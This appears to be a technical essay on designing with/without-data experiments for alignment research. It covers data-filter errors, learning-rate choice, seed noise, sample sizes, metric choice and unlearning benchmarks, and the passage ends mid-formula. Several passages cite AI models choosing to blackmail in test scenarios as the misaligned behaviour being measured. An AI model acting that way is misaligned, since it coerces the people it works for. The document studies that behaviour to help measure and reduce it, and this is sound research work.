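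Filtering training data may work better against dangerous biology knowledge than against misaligned behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another research group, one of them trained without toxic and harmful text. That model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into giving harmful answers, and considerably easier to corrupt with a prompt full of examples. They suggest that filtering works well for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity or willingness to help with crimes, which don't depend on precise knowledge.

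Blackmail would count as a propensity. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, removing most text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices by less than a third. A researcher who removes science fiction should probably expect a result closer to that than to the near-guessing scores on the biology cloze test.

### What Anthropic's 33% measures

Chen and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and reported that this reduced harmful capability by 33%. In their medium-sized model, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They computed the share of the capability that remained after subtracting the 25% that guessing would give:

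(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model's lead over guessing was one third smaller than the unfiltered model's, a drop of 2.9 percentage points in accuracy. The one-third reduction does not measure how much less useful the model became to someone building a weapon, or how much of the dangerous text the filter removed.

Subtracting chance is reasonable, since a model that knew nothing would still score 25%, but dividing by a small number magnifies errors. Chen and colleagues give each accuracy as plus or minus 0.4 points. If those are independent standard errors, the reduction is 33% plus or minus about 6 points. They also chose the filter and its threshold from several they had tried, partly by looking at these same scores, which tends to exaggerate the result slightly. Testing a new pair of models at the chosen threshold, on questions not used in the choice, would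 give a fairer estimate.

O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter reduced dangerous knowledge, by the same formula, by 42% on the robust multiple-choice questions and by slightly more than 100% on the cloze test, even though both figures compare the same two models. A percentage reduction therefore means little unless the reader knows the test and the two raw scores used to calculate it.

### When the filter misses documents

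O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list caught 98% of the documents on dangerous topics in a labelled test set. They did not measure what share it caught in the real corpus, because labelling enough documents would have taken too much work.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this gap matters. They tested their classifiers on documents that language models had written as answers to harmful and harmless questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. But when they used it to review what a smaller classifier had flagged in the real corpus, the model trained on the resulting data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. Real web pages may have differed too much from the test documents.

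Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how much a few leftover examples can matter. They trained small models to predict moves in chess games and tested how well the models responded to check. In some runs, the models learned from only a fraction f of the moves that answer a check. The rest stayed in the text, but the models' predictions of them didn't count toward the training loss.

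Marosi and Antal compared models that were equally good at predicting everything else. They measured the odds of a legal reply, meaning its probability divided by the probability of a move that leaves the king in check. These odds followed a simple rule:

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

A model that learned from none of these moves still picked up some of the skill from the rest of the games. Its odds were about 13% of the fully trained model's early in training, but only about 1.5% later, because the fully trained model had improved more. The table applies the rule to a hypothetical case in which the fully trained model chooses a legal reply 95% of the time.

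| Share of examples left in | Legal replies, early in training | Legal replies, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 15% | 83% | 76% |
| 2% | 74% | 40% |
| None | 71% | 22% |

Late in training, removing every example would lower the rate by 73 points. A filter that misses 2% of the examples lowers it by 55 points. One that misses 15%, as *DETER*'s medical classifier would at its most balanced setting, lowers it by only 19, so the model meant to be trained without the data still shows most of its effect.

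The rule predicted the chess results closely, and it also worked for country capitals in a 7-billion-parameter language model. It was much less accurate for several other skills, such as playing Othello and writing chemical formulas, so the table is only a guide to what might happen with stories about AI. Marosi and Antal also chose at random which examples to keep, whereas the examples left in by a filter are the unusual ones it misses. A leftover story about a sinister talking lift may teach a model less about AI than a typical robot novel.

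A researcher can estimate how much a filter misses by checking a random sample of the retained documents by hand, but the sample has to be large. If 1% of the corpus is on the subject and the filter misses 15% of that, only about one retained document in 660 is a miss, and a sample of 2,000 would contain about three. Training another model with a stricter filter is more expensive but more informative. If the effect of filtering grows a good deal, either the first filter missed too much or the stricter one is also removing other data that matters.

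### When the filter removes too much

O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, so they lost some harmless documents. Their classifier confirmed the removal of a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. Of the labelled test documents that the keyword list flagged, 42% to 56% were not on a dangerous topic.

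The share of removed documents that were harmless is probably higher in the real corpus, where dangerous documents are rarer. When O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier to a stricter threshold, it confirmed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents as dangerous. The keyword list removed 8.42% of the corpus, so if about 1% of the corpus was dangerous, at most about one in eight of the removed documents was dangerous.

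The filtered model is then also trained on less general biology and less text about the pandemic, so a lower score could come from losing that text or from losing the text of interest. *DETER* gives an idea of how much losing the other text matters. Removing a fifth of the corpus as medical raised a 1-billion-parameter model's loss on the correct answers to medical questions by 1.27. Its loss on questions about biology, which the filter was meant to keep, rose by 0.44, about a third as much. Its loss on the kind of general text that remained fell slightly, as one would expect of a model trained on more of it.

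Control runs can help separate these effects. The simplest removes the same amount of text at random. Marosi and Antal ran this control on their chess models. Ignoring 90% of the moves that answer a check delayed the skill considerably. The models had to become 0.40 nats better at predicting everything else before they reached the same level. Ignoring equally many random moves caused no delay. The delay therefore came from losing those particular examples rather than from a general shortage of training.

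*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compared a method for choosing training text with random selection, to check whether the method succeeded only because it picked pages that overlapped with the test questions. The experiment removed every document that shared a run of 13 words with a test item, selected again from the rest, and trained new 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens. The method's advantage over randomly chosen text fell from 4.13 to 3.40 points, so most of the advantage did not come from overlap.

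Removing random documents is a weak control for a filter that takes out too much biology, because most random documents are about other things. A better control removes the documents the filter flags by mistake and keeps the ones it is meant to catch. For the science-fiction question, this control could remove novels and articles about friendly or faulty computers and keep those about treacherous ones. If misalignment falls as much in this run as in the main one, the absence of treacherous computers does not explain the drop.

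O'Brien and colleagues' two filters come close to such a test, since the weak filter put back scientific documents that the classifier had cleared. The model trained with the weak filter scored 1.6 points higher on general knowledge than the one trained with the strong filter. On dangerous knowledge, it scored 1.4 points lower on one test and 2.3 points higher on the other. This fits the idea that the cleared documents taught mostly harmless things, but with one model per filter, differences this small could easily come from the random seed.

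### Choosing the learning rate

Training both models with the same settings seems like the obvious choice. In *DataComp-LM*, a widely used benchmark for training data, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) fixed the architecture and all the training settings at each model size, so that any difference between two models would come from the data. They also reported that the benefits of better data were largely independent of the settings.

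Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found a counterexample in the corpus that this benchmark had produced. They made a second version by removing repetitive documents more strictly, then trained 125-million-parameter GPT-2 models on each version with three seeds. The original corpus gave a lower loss and better benchmark scores at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version did better on both at a slightly higher rate. Anyone who tested only one of these rates would have reached a firm conclusion that depended on an arbitrary choice.

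The explanation starts from a single training step. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the training data, g_val the gradient of the loss on the validation text used for testing, and η the learning rate. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature, gives the change in validation loss:

change ≈ −η (g_val · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

The first term measures how far the training data pushes the model in a direction that also helps on the validation text. In the second term, H describes the curvature of the validation loss, and the term grows when the step overshoots. Because this term contains η squared, it hardly matters at a very small learning rate but can determine the outcome at a larger one.

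Suppose dataset A has a first product of 1.0 and a curvature product gᵀHg of 10, while dataset B has 0.9 and 6.

| Learning rate | Change in loss with A | Change in loss with B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0095 | −0.0087 | A |
| 0.05 | −0.0375 | −0.0375 | Tie |
| 0.10 | −0.0500 | −0.0600 | B |

Dataset A gives a better update direction, but steps that are too large do more harm with it. This explains why a reversal can happen but doesn't predict when one will, because real training takes many thousands of steps with a more complicated update rule.

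Wang and colleagues argue that developers care how well each dataset performs with its best settings, since they will tune the settings before a large run. Tuning every small model separately would take a lot of compute, so the researchers propose training the small models at a very low learning rate, about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, where GPT-2 would normally use 3 × 10⁻⁴. The first term then dominates, and it tends to rank datasets the same way in small and large models. For a simplified kind of network, they prove that if the network is wide enough and the learning rate low enough, two datasets almost always rank in the same order as the best results each could achieve in an infinitely wide network.

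They tested the idea on 23 data recipes, or ways of assembling a training corpus. Ten varied the mix of sources in the Pile, a public collection of text, and six of these left out one source, such as Wikipedia or medical papers. Three recipes were existing web corpora, six mixed higher- and lower-quality web pages in different proportions, and four removed repetitive documents with varying strictness. For the larger models, which had up to 1 billion parameters, they tuned learning rate, batch size and weight decay separately for each recipe. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

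When the small models were trained at a very low learning rate, the rank correlation between GPT-2 (125 million parameters) and Pythia (1 billion) was above 0.95, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Wang and colleagues give that learning rate as 10⁻⁵ in their text but 10⁻⁶ in the caption of the matching figure. Both are in the range they recommend, so the difference matters little in practice. With GPT-2 Large as the larger model, the correlations for three kinds of small model were about 0.75 or less at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at low ones.

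Wang and colleagues showed this only for loss and five standard benchmarks of common sense and simple science, so it may not carry over to alignment behaviour. A model trained at a very low learning rate learns slowly and may end up too weak to follow a blackmail scenario. The method also ranks datasets without measuring the size of the difference between them, which is usually what an alignment researcher wants to know. Wang and colleagues tested only training in which the model sees each document once, so their results don't cover repeating documents to fill a gap.

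The low learning rate therefore can't replace normal training for alignment questions, but the warning about identical settings still applies. O'Brien and colleagues used the same settings for all their models and did little tuning. Their filters lowered the cloze score by about ten points or more. A slightly different learning rate seems unlikely to reverse an effect that large, but an effect of two or three points would be more doubtful.

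Training both models at three learning rates around the usual one takes relatively little compute and checks whether the effect keeps its sign and rough size. With 1-billion-parameter models trained on 20 billion tokens, this takes six runs, or about 630 H100-hours in total at the efficiency of Tice and colleagues' runs, not counting repeats with new seeds.

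## Telling an effect from retraining noise

Those repeats matter because the same data and recipe can produce different models, and each retraining run yields only one of them. If a model trained without some text misbehaves five points less often than a model trained with it, the text may be the cause, but two models trained on identical data might also differ by five points. To tell whether the text had an effect, a researcher has to know how much models differ when only the seed changes.

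### How much models differ between seeds

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public measurement of retraining noise at small sizes. It retrained five Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine times each, for a total of fifty runs including the originals. Each new seed changed the initial weights and how documents were shuffled and packed into batches.

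Much of the results were stable across seeds. Average accuracy varied little between models of the same size, with two exceptions described below. The models also learned grammar and word meaning at about the same points in training.

Individual answers were much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's answers with those of the first seed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. By the end of training, the score was about 0.5. On a four-option test where chance agreement is 25%, a score of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to about five questions in eight. A researcher who retrains once and compares the answers to a few prompts will therefore see a lot of noise, even if the average over a thousand prompts is reliable.

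The two exceptions were both 410-million-parameter models. Their accuracy fell more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and they were the only runs, including the forty with smaller models, in which the loss suddenly spiked during training. Ten runs at this size are too few to estimate how often such failures happen, but if two in ten were the true rate, a single with/without pair would include at least one failed run 36% of the time.

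A researcher should decide before training what counts as a failed run. The rule should depend on the training loss, not on the behaviour being studied, and should apply equally to both sides of the comparison. Otherwise it is too easy to find reasons to discard runs that gave an unwelcome answer.

Larger models also vary between training runs. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, with three seeds each. For some corpora, the standard deviation between seeds at 1 billion parameters reached 2 percentage points on most tests. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Substantial differences remained when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights varied.

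Safety measurements can be noisy too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports fine-tuning the same models on the same data with five seeds. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. All the runs began from the same pretrained weights, so this spread doesn't include the randomness of pretraining.

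### Changing one row of one batch

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured how a single training passage affects a model. They trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of web text, using eight seeds in each of four conditions. At step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate reached its peak, they replaced one row of a 256-row batch. The new row differed between conditions only in a 194-token passage in the middle.

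One passage told the true story of Jimmie Nicol, who briefly replaced Ringo Starr as the Beatles' drummer. Another told a made-up story about a Beatles pianist called Gizmo Harrington, and a third consisted of random characters. In the fourth condition, the "twin", the original row stayed in place. Speck and Shepard matched the two stories so that they changed the batch's gradient by the same amount, to within 0.14%.

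Within each seed, the four models were bit-for-bit identical until step 200. Speck and Shepard confirmed this by comparing hashes of the weights, and they made the rest of training deterministic. Any later difference between models with the same seed must therefore come from the replaced row, a level of control that very few with/without experiments have.

The measure of learning was how much better a passage was predicted by models that had seen it than by models that had seen the other story. Fifty steps after the change, the difference was 0.039 nats per token for the Harrington passage and 0.044 for the Nicol passage, and both differences were positive in all eight seeds. By the end of training, they were 0.0095 for Harrington and −0.0093 for Nicol, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

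Whether the data show that the models had forgotten both passages depends on how small an effect the experiment could have detected. Speck and Shepard report the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that the experiment would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. At the end of training, it was 0.025 nats for Harrington and 0.079 nats for Nicol.

For Harrington, then, an effect that had stayed at 0.039 nats would very probably have shown up. The 95% interval for the final effect, calculated from the reported figures, runs from about −0.009 to 0.028, which excludes 0.039. For Nicol, the interval runs from about −0.067 to 0.048, which includes the original 0.044. The experiment shows that the effect of the Harrington passage shrank, but it can't rule out that the Nicol effect persisted in full. Readers need the minimum detectable effects to see that the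 Harrington null result is more informative than the Nicol one.

The choice of comparison also mattered. If Speck and Shepard had compared each model with its twin, they would have found a significant difference of 0.052 nats at the end of training, in all eight seeds, on a passage the model had never seen. A model and its twin differ by the whole row of 1,024 tokens, and the models with a replaced row drifted in a shared direction. Only the comparison between two models with replaced rows isolates the effect of the passage.

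For the main comparison they had planned in advance, they blended each model's weights with its twin's in varying proportions and measured how far the loss rose. This "barrier" averaged 0.15 nats, against 4.93 for two twins with different seeds. The barriers for the true and false stories differed by 0.007, well below the minimum detectable effect of 0.032.

Yet the distance between the weights of a changed model and its twin was 44% of the distance between models with different seeds. Training on random characters moved the weights as far as training on a story did. Weight distance is therefore a poor measure of what a model learned from its data, because any disturbance increases it.

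These results come from one pair of stories, one model size and one point early in training, and the measurements of learning were not planned in advance. They also concern only 194 tokens out of 2.5 billion, whereas a corpus contains thousands of stories about treacherous computers, spread throughout training. A model could easily forget each story and still learn the plot they share.

### How many runs a comparison needs

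The number of runs depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise. Call the runs on one side of a comparison an arm. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ the effect the researcher wants to detect, the number of runs needed in each arm is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The factor of two accounts for noise in both arms. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the same values to calculate how many questions a test needs.

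Suppose the misalignment rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and removing some text lowers the rate by 5 points. Then n = 2 × 7.84 × 9 / 25 = 5.6, so each arm needs six runs. This formula treats σ as known. If the researcher must estimate σ from the same runs, six per arm give only about a 74% chance of detecting the effect, and each arm needs seven to pass 80%.

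| Runs per arm | 95% range of the measured difference | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±8.3 points | 11.9 points |
| 3 | ±4.8 | 6.9 |
| 6 | ±3.4 | 4.8 |
| 12 | ±2.4 | 3.4 |
| 24 | ±1.7 | 2.4 |

With one run per arm, a true effect of 5 points could easily appear as 12 or −2, and its sign would be wrong about one time in eight. A researcher who reported only differences above 8.3 points would exaggerate this effect by at least two thirds whenever they reported it. Three runs per arm narrow the range to ±4.8 points if σ is already known, or to ±6.8 if it has to be estimated from those six runs.

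Large effects need far fewer runs. *ReScraper* (2026) compared two ways of cleaning web text by training 400-million-parameter models on the output of each, with five seeds per method. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of just under 0.004. The worst model from the better method beat the best model from the other, so two seeds per method would probably have been enough. Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, but if their seeds also varied by 3 points, their 14-point drop would be well outside the range expected from seed noise in a single pair of models.

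Many researchers still train a single model per condition and use the remaining compute elsewhere. *SPICE* (2026), on training models across loosely connected machines, defends this choice on grounds of cost and prioritizes tuning the training settings. It cites a related study in which the loss of 134-million-parameter models had a standard deviation of at most 0.011 across four seeds. Borrowing a noise estimate is much better than having none, but at that level of noise, two single runs could differ by up to about 0.03 from the seed alone.

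A group that plans to remove several kinds of text can also save compute by comparing every filtered arm with a single shared arm trained on all the data. It makes sense to train the shared arm with extra seeds, since an unlucky average there would distort every comparison.

### When sharing seeds helps

Researchers often use the same seeds in both arms, so that each model has a partner with the same initial weights and data order. They then analyse the difference within each pair. If ρ is the correlation between partners' scores, the variance of the average difference over n pairs is

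2σ²(1 − ρ) / n

Pairing halves the variance when the correlation is 0.5, so the example above would need about five pairs instead of seven runs per arm. Pairing doesn't reduce the variance if the correlation is zero.

Speck and Shepard's paired models were matched about as closely as possible and started out identical, but pairing hardly reduced the noise in their main measure, the barrier. The barriers in the two story conditions had standard deviations of 0.016 and 0.024. If they varied independently, their difference should have had a standard deviation of 0.029, and the observed value was 0.028. More than 9,000 steps of training had made the paired models' remaining fluctuations nearly independent.

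At step 200, the two stories produced batch losses that differed by less than 0.0002, but pairing made the difference unmistakable because the weights were still identical within each seed. This suggests that sharing seeds helps most when the arms separate late, for example when both start from the same base model and differ only in post-training. If the change comes at the start of pretraining, the paired models have much more time to drift apart.

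If all the seeds in both arms start from the same base model, the error bars describe the data's effect on that model, and another base model might respond differently. Using several base models, each in both arms, would give a more general answer.

Sharing seeds takes almost no effort, so researchers might as well do it, but they should measure the correlation before relying on it. They should also check that paired runs share a data order. In software that shuffles documents and then packs them into fixed-length sequences, removing one document can shift the text in many later sequences, even with the same seed. To avoid this, researchers need to replace each removed document with one of the same length in the same position.

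Paired differences are useful to report even when they don't reduce the noise. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training on artificial data before ordinary text helps 3-billion-parameter models, with three seeds per arm. The effect on each category of practical tasks had the same sign in every seed. The effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single pair could have shown either a gain or a loss. Scores on that test differed by 1.6 points across seeds among the models trained only on ordinary text.

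### Error bars over prompts and over seeds

Most published error bars estimate how much a score would change if the same model faced different questions, and leave out variation from retraining. Suppose that one model gives misaligned answers in 40% of 1,000 scenarios and another, trained without some of the text, does so in 35%. If we treat the scenarios as a random sample, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so the five-point drop looks statistically significant.

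By that calculation, these two models probably differ, but the seed could still be the cause. If the true rate also varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error rises to 4.8 points and the 95% range is about ±9 points. Using 100,000 scenarios would nearly eliminate the uncertainty from the questions, but the range would still be more than ±8 points, and only more training runs could reduce it further.

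Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of noise in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens, changing only the initial weights. They found that the standard deviation between seeds is generally well below the 95% confidence interval over questions. This comparison makes the seed noise look a little too small, because a 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. The table divides their intervals by 1.96 to put both on the same scale.

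| Test | Questions | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error over questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 2.15 points | 4.23 points |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

The choice of questions adds more noise than the seed on small tests, but less on some large ones. The seed figures would probably be higher if the data order had varied too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice as large as the sampling error researchers usually report.

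*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that running many seeds on one fixed set of questions cannot show how the results would change with another set. Testing twenty seeds on the same twelve blackmail scenarios gives a precise answer about those twelve. But if they all involve an engineer with an embarrassing secret, the answer may not hold for other kinds of blackmail, let alone for sabotage.

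Scenarios made from a common template also give less information than the same number of unrelated scenarios. A thousand scenarios made by changing the names and job titles in twenty stories are much closer to twenty observations than to a thousand. Miller shows how to correct for this by treating related questions as a cluster. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

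The remaining noise comes from the model's answers, which vary when they are sampled at random. Researchers can reduce this by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. They should also compare the two models question by question, since both tend to get the same questions wrong. For HumanEval, Wang estimates that the two steps together lower the difference needed for significance from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Both take far less compute than training another model, so it makes sense to do them before training with more seeds.

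### Choosing what to measure

Loss is the least noisy outcome. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, the minimum detectable effect on held-out text was only 0.0013 nats with eight seeds. But loss on general text may hardly change when a model's behaviour does, because the relevant passages are a small part of the text. Loss on chosen passages is more relevant, though it still measures prediction rather than behaviour.

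Accuracy is closer to behaviour but often useless in small models. After 210 billion tokens, Madaan and colleagues' models scored 25.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. No change to the data could have lowered that score much, so a null result would not have shown that a change had no effect. On a cloze version of the test, which omits the list of options, the models scored 37.5%, and the standard deviation between seeds fell from 0.57 to 0.22 points.

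Measuring the probability of the correct answer is often more useful than counting correct answers, because it can show effects that don't change accuracy. If removing some data lowers that probability from 20% to 15% while another answer stays at 40%, the model is wrong both times, so accuracy stays the same.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of measure matters, using models that Magnusson and colleagues had trained on 25 corpora. The signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the models' average score. The noise is the standard deviation of a single model's score over the last few checkpoints of its training run, also divided by the average. A useful test has a high ratio of signal to noise.

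They then checked how often two 150-million-parameter models trained on different corpora ranked in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models trained on those corpora. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table compares the usual score with a measure based on the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length.

| Test | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, probability | Pairs ranked correctly, usual score | Pairs ranked correctly, probability |
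|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83% | 95% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55% | 80% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |

Small models can solve hardly any of the mathematics problems, so their accuracy provides almost no information about the corpus. The probability they give to a correct solution is far more informative. That advantage doesn't hold on every benchmark, as PIQA shows. Magnusson and colleagues also found that as small models approached the size of the target model, their accuracy often predicted the target's accuracy better than these probabilities did.

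The 25 corpora differ a great deal, so a test that separates them easily may still miss the effect of removing one kind of text in an alignment experiment. Heineman and colleagues also use the variation within one run as a substitute for the variation between seeds, which takes more compute to measure. In 20 extra 1-billion-parameter runs, they confirmed that tests with noisier scores within a run tend to have noisier scores between seeds. This helps in choosing a test, but the last few versions of a run that failed halfway through may have identical scores. Averaging scores over a run's last few versions reduces one source of noise and is worth doing, but it can't replace another seed.

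Small models are also hard to test for blackmail, because a model with 1 billion parameters can't read a company's emails, discover an affair and write a convincing threat. Researchers can instead describe the situation and ask the model to choose between blackmail and acceptance, or measure the probability it gives each option. This works even in very weak models and gives a fairly precise number. But the number may reflect only the model's prediction of how such a story would continue. A stronger model could predict blackmail in fiction and still refuse to commit it.

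A drop in stated choices is therefore evidence about what the model learned to expect of AI systems, and weaker evidence about what a capable model would do. One way to test whether stated choices track actions is to find the smallest model that can carry out a simple version of the task, train it with several seeds in both arms, and check whether the two change together. If only the stated choices change, they are not a good enough substitute for measuring actions.

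### More seeds, more sizes or one larger run

All of this has to fit a compute budget. If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, the compute for a run grows with the square of the model's size, so a 500-million-parameter run takes a quarter as much as a 1-billion-parameter run. The table shows three ways to use the compute of twelve 1-billion-parameter runs, assuming that results vary by 3 points between seeds at every size.

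| Plan | Runs per arm | 95% range of the measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| More seeds | 6 at 1 billion parameters | ±3.4 points |
| Two sizes | 3 at 1 billion and 12 at 500 million | ±4.8 and ±2.4 |
| One larger pair | 1 at about 2.4 billion | ±8.3 |

For an effect of 5 points, the larger pair is the worst choice because its result would be too noisy to interpret, even though it is closer in size to the target model. It makes more sense when the effect is very large or when smaller models can't do the task at all.

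The choice between more seeds and more sizes is harder, because extra seeds at one size can't show how the effect changes with size. For example, in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) mixed 100 million tokens of specialised text with ordinary web text and varied how many times the models trained on the specialised part. With scientific and mathematical text, 16 passes gave a lower loss than 8 at 50 million parameters, but 8 passes gave the lower loss at larger sizes, by 0.10 nats at 80 million and 0.52 at 520 million. In two separate experiments with six seeds each, 8 passes gave a lower loss in all twelve pairs of 520-million-parameter models.

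Training a hundred seeds at 50 million parameters would only have made a researcher more certain of the wrong answer for the larger model. Even a few seeds at each of three sizes would have revealed the change. Wang and Kanamori used the trend from 35 million to 80 million parameters to choose three promising numbers of passes for larger models. For two other kinds of text, the three included the best of the seven numbers they had tested, at both 200 million and 520 million parameters.

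Magnusson and colleagues' results give more support to experimenting at a single model size. Ranking corpora by the scores of 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two corpora would be better at 1 billion parameters for about 80% of pairs. Eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes did no better for the same compute. The results may differ because a better corpus tends to help models of every size, whereas the harm from repeating text grows as models get better at memorising it. It isn't clear whether the effect of science fiction on blackmail is more like the first case or the second. Some behaviours may also appear at a given size with one seed but not another.

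It is sensible to start by training about five seeds in one arm at the smallest size where the behaviour is measurable, to estimate the noise. The researcher can then train enough pairs at that size to detect the smallest effect that would matter, and use the rest of the budget for a second size rather than more precision at the first. With the numbers above, the two-size plan measures the change in the effect between 500 million and 1 billion parameters to within about 5.4 points. That is precise enough to detect a 6-point effect vanishing or doubling, but not a 5-point effect growing to 7.

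## Scoring unlearning and capability removal against a retrained model

Researchers score an unlearned model by comparing it with the retrained reference and the original model. They have to choose what to ask the models, how to measure the difference between their answers, and how large a difference to tolerate. A bad choice on any of these can make a failed method look successful.

### TOFU and MUSE

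*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark built around this comparison. The researchers had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Since the authors don't exist, a model can only have learned about them from this dataset. The researchers fine-tuned two language models on all 200 authors, then tried to make each model forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. They compared the result with the same pretrained model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

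To measure forgetting, they used a truth ratio for each question:

truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) / P(correct answer)^(1/length)

The average is over five wrong answers. Length is counted in tokens. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so that long answers are not penalised. The correct answer is reworded because a model may have memorised the exact wording it was trained on.

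Carmen Montenegro, one of the invented authors, writes historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers is that she writes romance. Suppose the original model assigns a per-token probability of 0.60 to the correct answer and an average of 0.15 to the wrong ones. The truth ratio is then 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. A model that was not trained on data about her might assign 0.30 and 0.27, for a ratio of 0.27/0.30 = 0.90.

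Maini and colleagues use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of the reference. For each value, the test compares the share of each model's ratios that lie below it. It then converts the largest difference between the two shares into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. The benchmark reports this p-value as "forget quality", so higher is better.

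But a high p-value is weak evidence of a match, because a small sample can also produce one. A forget set of two authors has 40 questions, and by the usual approximation the gap between the shares must reach about 0.30 for the p-value to fall below 0.05. With twenty authors and 400 questions, a gap of about 0.10 is enough. The same imperfect method can therefore pass on a small forget set and fail on a large one. Even on the smallest set, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05. A few scored well on larger sets, but only after losing much of their other ability. One unlearned model answered a question about an author's plans by repeating the word "running".

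*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on 7-billion-parameter models, using real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. The table gives some of the news results, scored from 0 to 100 by how many words a model's output shares with the true text.

| Model | Reciting forgotten articles | Questions on forgotten articles | Questions on retained articles |
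|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with training on retained articles | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |

The reference scores 33.1 on questions about articles it never read, partly because this kind of score counts ordinary shared words, so zero is the wrong target. Gradient ascent alone reaches zero by destroying the model. Adding training on the retained articles brings the second column close to the reference, which would look like a success if it were the only result reported, but the model recites much less than it should and has lost half of what it was meant to keep.

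Lee and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could tell which articles the model had been made to forget. Their attack looks at how improbable the model finds the least likely tokens of a text, and tries to separate forgotten articles from ones the model never saw. Its success is measured by the area under a curve, or AUC, where 0.5 means no better than guessing and values near 0 or 1 mean almost perfect separation. They compare the unlearned model with the reference:

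privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of reference) / AUC of reference

Unlearning can overshoot the reference as well as fall short of it. The original model scores −99.8%, and gradient ascent with training on retained articles scores +108%. The model trained with gradient ascent assigns the forgotten articles such low probability that an outsider can identify them by that alone.

Neither TOFU nor MUSE retrains a model from random weights. The reference and the original share their pretraining and differ only in fine-tuning. This takes little compute, and in the news test the base model, Llama 2, could not have seen the articles in pretraining because it came out before they did. But the original was trained on the forget set in a short, late stage, and a method might succeed mostly by undoing that stage. A good score on either benchmark is therefore only weak evidence that a method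 could remove the influence of stories scattered through pretraining, especially since training order mattered so much in Yu and colleagues' work on retrain equivalence.

### Comparing with a set of retrained models

A single reference is also just one of the models that retraining could have produced. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) evaluates unlearning with the KL divergence of margins, or KLOM, which compares a set of unlearned models with a set of retrained ones. For each test example, every model gives a margin:

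margin = ln(p / (1 − p))

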